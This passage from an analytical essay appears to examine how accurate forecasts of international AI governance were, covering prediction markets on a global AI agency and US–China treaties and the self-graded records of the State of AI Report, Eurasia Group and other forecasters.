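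Forecasters had become more optimistic by June 2026, even though their estimate had dropped slightly to 47%. If the chance of creating an agency were the same every year, a 50% chance over the five years from December 2024 would shrink to about 38% over the three and a half years left in June 2026. Their estimate stayed well above that, so they must have seen something encouraging, perhaps the UN panel or the renewed attention to safety.

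Manifold's traders were even more hopeful, but their forecasts were inconsistent. In October 2025 they put the chance of a global organisation responsible for AI safety and regulation existing by the end of 2028 at 40%. Yet Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* stood at 64% for a body resembling the IAEA by the end of May 2027. Such a body would almost certainly also count as a global organisation of the first kind, so the probability for the earlier deadline should have been lower.

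The watchdog question's criteria require news reports comparing the body to the IAEA to be available by 31 May 2023, the day after the open letter that inspired the question. The year is presumably a mistake for 2027, but read literally, the question could never resolve Yes.

The London market was easier to get right because, when its price was 18% in October 2025, less than three months remained to found an international organisation and Britain had created only a national institute. That price would earn a Brier score of about 0.03, which looks good, but the price should have been close to zero.

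Forecasters were much more sceptical about treaties between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In May 2023 Metaculus published the results of a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the two countries would sign a treaty requiring each to be open about its large training runs. Only five or six people answered a typical question, but this is the only forecast here that certainly dates from the first half of 2023.

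The crowd on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) was about equally doubtful. The question opened in March 2024, and a constant forecast of about 1% would have earned the same score as the crowd for the 2025 deadline. The forecast for 2030 then fell roughly in proportion to the time remaining. A separate question covered only whether the two countries would sign a treaty. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 26% chance that they would sign one before 2030 and a 16% chance that they would be party to one by then. Together, these imply about a 60% chance that a treaty, if signed, would take effect for both countries in time. That seems high, because the US Senate normally has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote.

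By June 2026, the chance of a US–China treaty before 2030 had fallen to 12% on Metaculus, while the chance of the international agency was 47%. Both figures appear among the related questions listed on *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* Many forecasters must therefore have imagined an agency that the United States or China would not join, or one too weak to need a treaty between them.

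### Was "limited progress" an easy forecast?

Eurasia Group expected governance to fall short, and the State of AI Report predicted limited progress too. These were fairly safe predictions, because earlier international rules had taken a long time to develop. Siegele notes that the civil aviation organisation, founded in 1944, held decades of discussions before it began to set air-traffic rules. Diplomats began formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and it took effect in 1997.

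But treaties can move quickly. The IAEA came into being less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. To match that pace, counting from Guterres's endorsement, an AI agency would have to exist by early 2027. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring early warning of such accidents, and it took effect that October. This supports Eurasia Group's view that a crisis can force governments to act. The workshop participants similarly thought a moderate AI catastrophe would raise the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 from 10% to 30%.

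Pessimistic forecasts could also be wrong. Participants in the same workshop gave a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. Biden ordered such reporting five months later. If his order counts despite its later revocation, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. Participants considered a reporting requirement and a treaty with China almost equally unlikely, although a president could impose the requirement alone, while the treaty would need the agreement of both governments and usually the Senate.

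"Limited progress" is also too vague to be of much use, because it fits both a world with a UN panel and a European treaty and a world with neither. In late 2023, a forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that a binding AI treaty would open for signature by the end of 2024, because the Council of Europe's negotiators already had a published draft. The forecaster could also have put the chance of a treaty binding both the United States and China by the end of 2026 at no more than a few percent. Both forecasts would have scored well, and they would have been more useful than "limited progress" to a government deciding where to send its diplomats.

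## The records of forecasters who graded themselves

Several organisations that made predictions for 2023 or 2024 later published assessments of their own accuracy, and most rated themselves well. But these assessments are weak evidence of skill at predicting AI policy, because few of the graded predictions were about AI policy and the forecasters mostly chose what to grade and how strictly.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

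The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich and his team publish every autumn, has the fullest record. They have graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions and count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

None of the 69 predictions came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether getting 48% right is good. Getting 33 right would be outstanding if a typical prediction had a one-in-five chance of coming true, but about what anyone should expect if the chance was one in two.

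In July 2026 the authors broke down by subject the 59 predictions they had made up to 2024. Giving half credit for partly correct predictions, they scored 75% on industry, 67% on policy, 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics. They concluded that they were better at predicting technology and the people who build it than dealmakers and governments. But they scored higher on policy than on research, which doesn't fit that conclusion. The policy score is also based on only six predictions, and the geopolitics score on four.

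The ten policy and geopolitics predictions, which earned four hits, three partials and three misses, are too few to prove much. If chance alone had decided which four of these grades went to geopolitics, the geopolitics score would still have been 38% or less, as it was here, about a quarter of the time (in 55 of the 210 ways to pick four grades out of ten). With three hits out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from 12% to 88%.

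Adding the four policy and geopolitics predictions from the 2025 edition lowers the policy score to 64% and raises the geopolitics score to 43%, which closes about a quarter of the gap between them.

The scores also depend on how the authors sort their predictions into categories. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss and filed it under hardware. Filing it under geopolitics would have lowered the score for that category from 38% to 30%. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so the authors cite the prediction as an example of their most common failing, getting the direction right and the timing wrong.

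### The policy predictions of 2022 to 2024

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the authors' grade and a short reason for every past prediction, so anyone can check their work. The last column here applies the original wording and the twelve-month deadline more strictly:

| Edition | Prediction | Authors' grade | Stricter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected British, American or EU politician backs regulating advanced AI labs like biosafety labs | Miss | Miss |
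| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election | Partial | Miss |
| 2023 | An American or British regulator investigates Microsoft's deal with OpenAI on competition grounds | Hit | Hit |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes limited progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit | Hit |
| 2024 | Leading labs change how they collect data after court cases begin reaching trial | Hit | Partial |
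| 2024 | Early application of the EU AI Act is softer than expected | Partial | Partial |

The most generous grade was for the election prediction. *State of AI Report* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) gave it a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time," although the twelve months were already up. The report's definition of a partial also requires something close to the predicted event, and Benaich and Chalmers named no such event. They don't revise old verdicts, so the comment was still on the scorecard in late 2026, two years after the election.

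For the prediction about data, they cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid partnerships with publishers and other content owners. A settlement doesn't by itself change how a lab collects data, and such partnerships were not new. *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) had already cited OpenAI's licence for Shutterstock's images as evidence for an earlier prediction.

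The forecasters were fair to grade their global governance prediction a hit, although they cited only the Bletchley and Seoul summits and not the Council of Europe's binding convention, which had opened for signature a month earlier. Their grade of "partial" for the AI Act prediction also seems right, because the EU's main concession, postponing the high-risk rules, came the following summer, after the deadline.

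With the two stricter grades, the policy score falls from 67% to 50%.

Two of the 2023 edition's other hits are harder to defend. The first prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The evidence was a song from the previous year and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The second prediction was that a large AI company "acquires" a maker of chips for running AI models. A year later, Benaich and Chalmers quoted this as "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit, partly because the head of OpenAI was reportedly raising money for chips. They now note the change in the scorecard but still state that they never edit the original wording.

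The archive page for Benaich's *State of AI Report 2023* warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success", but that happened in both cases. If the song, the chip company and the election investigation count as misses, the edition's score falls from 60% to 35%.

Journalists tend to repeat such grades without checking them. Fortune (2024) relied on Benaich's own verdicts when it reported which of his predictions were right and which were wrong.

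### The AI Act prediction that only TIME printed

The 2023 edition nearly included a prediction about the AI Act. The day before it came out, *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023) listed six of its predictions in TIME. Five match the published ones almost word for word. The sixth, which isn't on the scorecard, was that problems with enforcement and interpretation would stop the AI Act from being widely adopted as a model of regulation.

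None of the ten predictions in the original report, which Benaich published on 12 October 2023, is about the AI Act. His launch letter of the same day (Air Street Press, 2023) lists ten topics and doesn't mention the act either. This suggests that no prediction about the act was dropped after publication. The most likely explanation is that TIME worked from an advance copy and Benaich changed the list just before publication.

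He would have done better to keep the prediction, because few other jurisdictions had followed the act by December 2026. It is harder to confirm that this happened for the reason he predicted.

### How Eurasia Group judged its 2023 list

In *Hold us accountable*, Eurasia Group's president, Ian Bremmer, reviewed all ten of the firm's top risks for 2023 shortly before the 2024 list appeared. He admitted two clear misses. The inflation forecast "mainly missed the mark", and the energy forecast was the biggest miss. The firm had predicted that oil would pass $100 a barrel by the end of the year, but it peaked just under $95 and then fell to between $75 and $80.

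Bremmer was proudest of the third entry, on AI, where he thought the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve". He wrote that very few political leaders had been thinking about AI's power to disrupt a year earlier, and that it was now on the agenda in every region.

The firm deserves some credit for ranking AI third among the world's political risks only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when it wasn't an obvious choice. That winter, Digital Watch, which publishes yearly predictions on digital policy, grouped AI with the metaverse and blockchain as existing technologies that would have to show they were more than hype.

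But Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) predicted that AI would erode trust, strengthen demagogues and disrupt markets, not that politicians would start paying attention. It even ended by observing that people usually ignore a technology's dangers until there is a crisis, whereas in 2023 governments rushed to respond without one. Bremmer's review says little about whether the predicted harms occurred. Its statement that AI "will enable disinformation on a massive scale" restates the forecast for another year.

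A few of the entry's claims could have been proved wrong. One was that new language models would "reliably pass the Turing test", in which a machine tries to convince judges in conversation that it is human. Checking this would have required the firm to specify how long the conversation lasts and how many judges the machine must fool. Another was that political actors would use armies of AI bots in the early American primary season and in elections in Spain and Pakistan that year. Pakistan didn't vote until February 2024, and the firm could have claimed success if a few bots had appeared anywhere else.

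The boldest claim was that AI-generated content would "overwhelm" some automated trading strategies and move markets. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, did push American share prices down, but only very slightly and for a few minutes. Overall, the entry deserves at most partial credit, because it got the direction right but exaggerated the size of the effect.

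Bremmer could call the oil forecast a miss because it included a price and a date. The AI entry had neither, so he could judge it by whether the subject had become important. A consultancy that wants a good record therefore has a reason to avoid numbers, though its clients would learn more from them.

His review was at least candid about oil and inflation. The firm has continued to review its own forecasts, always with insiders as judges. GZERO Media's *A look back at “Top Risks 2022”* was by a writer who disclosed that he had contributed to the lists for 18 years. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* still gave its verdicts in phrases such as "dead on the money".

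### Two scorecards on technology policy

The German Marshall Fund was harder on itself, but its January 2024 review covers only five of the 15 headings under which it made predictions in December 2022 (Tréhu and Goldstein, 2022, *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2023*).

One of the five was about AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Technology Policy Pipeline 2023* said that the EU would "likely finalize" the AI Act, that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI soon, and that federal agencies would take the lead instead. The Fund later called this "largely correct in substance", but admitted that it had underestimated how much people would talk about AI. That grade is slightly too high, because negotiators had reached only a provisional deal on the Act by the end of 2023. The two predictions about the US were correct, and they came before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

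The reviewers don't seem to have chosen the five headings to flatter themselves. They acknowledged that sanctions had hurt Russia's war economy less than they expected, that a predicted lawsuit over data transfers hadn't come, and that they may have been too quick to dismiss cooperation with Europe on export controls against China. The ten headings they left out included some easy successes, such as the prediction that Congress would probably not pass a general privacy law.

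The same article contains one of the best American predictions of the period. In January 2024 the German Marshall Fund correctly expected AI regulation in the United States to resemble privacy law, with a patchwork of state and local rules and no federal statute. It also correctly expected the Commerce Department to expand its export controls that year. But it didn't expect Congress to pass a TikTok ban in 2024, and that April Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban.

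Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, published its scorecard for *Tech Policy Trends 2023* (2023) too early, on 4 September 2023, with four months of the year left and the AI Act still in negotiation. It listed AI policy among its ten topics but put the grades in a separate download. The previous year, readers had to fill in a form to get the *Tech Policy Trends 2022 Scorecard*.

There was little to grade on AI. Access Partnership's *The future of AI policy* said only that the EU "could" pass the AI Act in 2023, which would make it the first major government with such a law. The EU didn't pass it that year, but the prediction gets no grade because "could" makes it true either way.

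### Eight out of eight in The Economist

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, answered nine questions for The Economist's preview of 2023. Eight had resolved by the end of the year, and according to Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist*, the magazine's editors judged all eight forecasts correct. The ninth question, on the war in Ukraine, was still open.

The eight questions covered global and Chinese growth, elections in Nigeria and Turkey, whether Vladimir Putin would lose power, whether Britain would hold an election, and whether there would be a clash over Taiwan or a Russian nuclear detonation. None was about AI. The correct answer to each of the last four was no.

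"Correct" here presumably means that the forecasters gave the highest probability to what happened, which tells us little unless we know how high it was. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who put 90% on each of eight unrelated outcomes would get all eight right only 43% of the time. At 80% each, they would do so 17% of the time. A perfect tally could therefore reflect easy questions, skill or luck.

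Comparing the company's forecasters with Financial Times readers is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions. The forecasters did better on eight of the nine questions that had resolved by the end of 2023. The company also grew out of a research team that won a four-year, 500-question tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. That is strong evidence of skill in forecasting world politics generally, but it only partly applies to AI policy, which has its own procedures.

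### What outside graders found

Independent gradings of consultancies are rare. The best example is the study by Lehner and colleagues described at the start. Nine of the 14 documents they graded came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. All 14 were from 2006 to 2011, and none was about AI.

The documents were a little overconfident at high probabilities. Of the 51 events they implied were about 90% likely, 41 (80%) happened. Accuracy varied widely between documents. Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan was off by 10 percentage points on average, while its forecast for Iran and Iraq that year was off by 62, worse than answering 50% to everything. The Iran and Iraq forecast implied an average probability of 32% for the events that happened and 50% for those that didn't.

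So one good report is weak evidence that a company's next one will be good. A consultancy's AI predictions would need the same kind of outside grading before anyone could compare them fairly with a crowd's.

Agreement between consultancies is a poor substitute for such a check. The French think tank Ifri (2025) describes a "geopolitical risk market" in which investment banks, specialised firms and consultancies produce a "geopolitical doxa", or received opinion. If they share a view of the world, their matching predictions aren't independent forecasts.

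### Are crowds better than experts?

Most research favours crowd forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarises the research as showing that combined forecasts often beat experts, that a rare group of "superforecasters" beats the crowd, and that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own field.

Some experts have done much better. Lehner and colleagues compared their documents with two earlier studies in which analysts gave numerical probabilities. In Philip Tetlock's study of more than ten thousand predictions over 14 years, political experts' calibration was off by about 15 percentage points, compared with 11 for the documents. A group of intelligence analysts who made 580 forecasts on the Middle East and Africa were slightly better calibrated than either. They were also far better at distinguishing events that would happen from those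 that wouldn't, scoring 0.58 on a measure of this skill, compared with 0.24 for the documents.

Part of the difference may come from the questions, as nobody gave all three groups the same ones. AI policy forecasts have the same problem, because in 2023 Metaculus forecasters and the lawyers and analysts who wrote about the AI Act rarely answered the same question on the same day. The DigiChina panel of specialists did not foresee that China would soften its draft rules, but there is no crowd forecast to compare with theirs.

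Scoring forecasters over many questions is a better way to find good ones than looking at their job titles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the American intelligence tournament tracked everyone's accuracy, which allowed it to identify people and methods that clearly beat the baselines. The paper recommends doing the same for AI questions that resolve within six to 24 months. It is still unknown whether the approach works for longer horizons.

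### The case for grading yourself

Self-grading takes much less work than the panel that Lehner and colleagues used, and without it most yearly predictions would get no grade. Outsiders can also correct the result if the forecaster publishes the original wording, the verdict and the reason together. Nobody could have found the generous grades in the State of AI Report if it had given only a percentage.

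The main objection to self-grading is that forecasters sell research, advice or their own reputation, and a good record helps them do so. They can improve their record without lying. They might, for example, grade partly correct predictions generously, grade before the year is over, review only five of 15 predictions, or judge a warning by whether its subject became popular. Even an honest forecaster may grade what they meant to predict instead of what they wrote.

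Fixed wording prevents some of this, but only if it is precise. The phrase "limited progress" stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but the forecasters could still decide afterwards what counted as limited. Good Judgment's arrangement with The Economist was better, because the questions were printed a year ahead and the editors, not the forecasters, decided the results. The editors also had an interest in the results, since the forecasts ran in their magazine, but it was less direct than the forecasters' interest.
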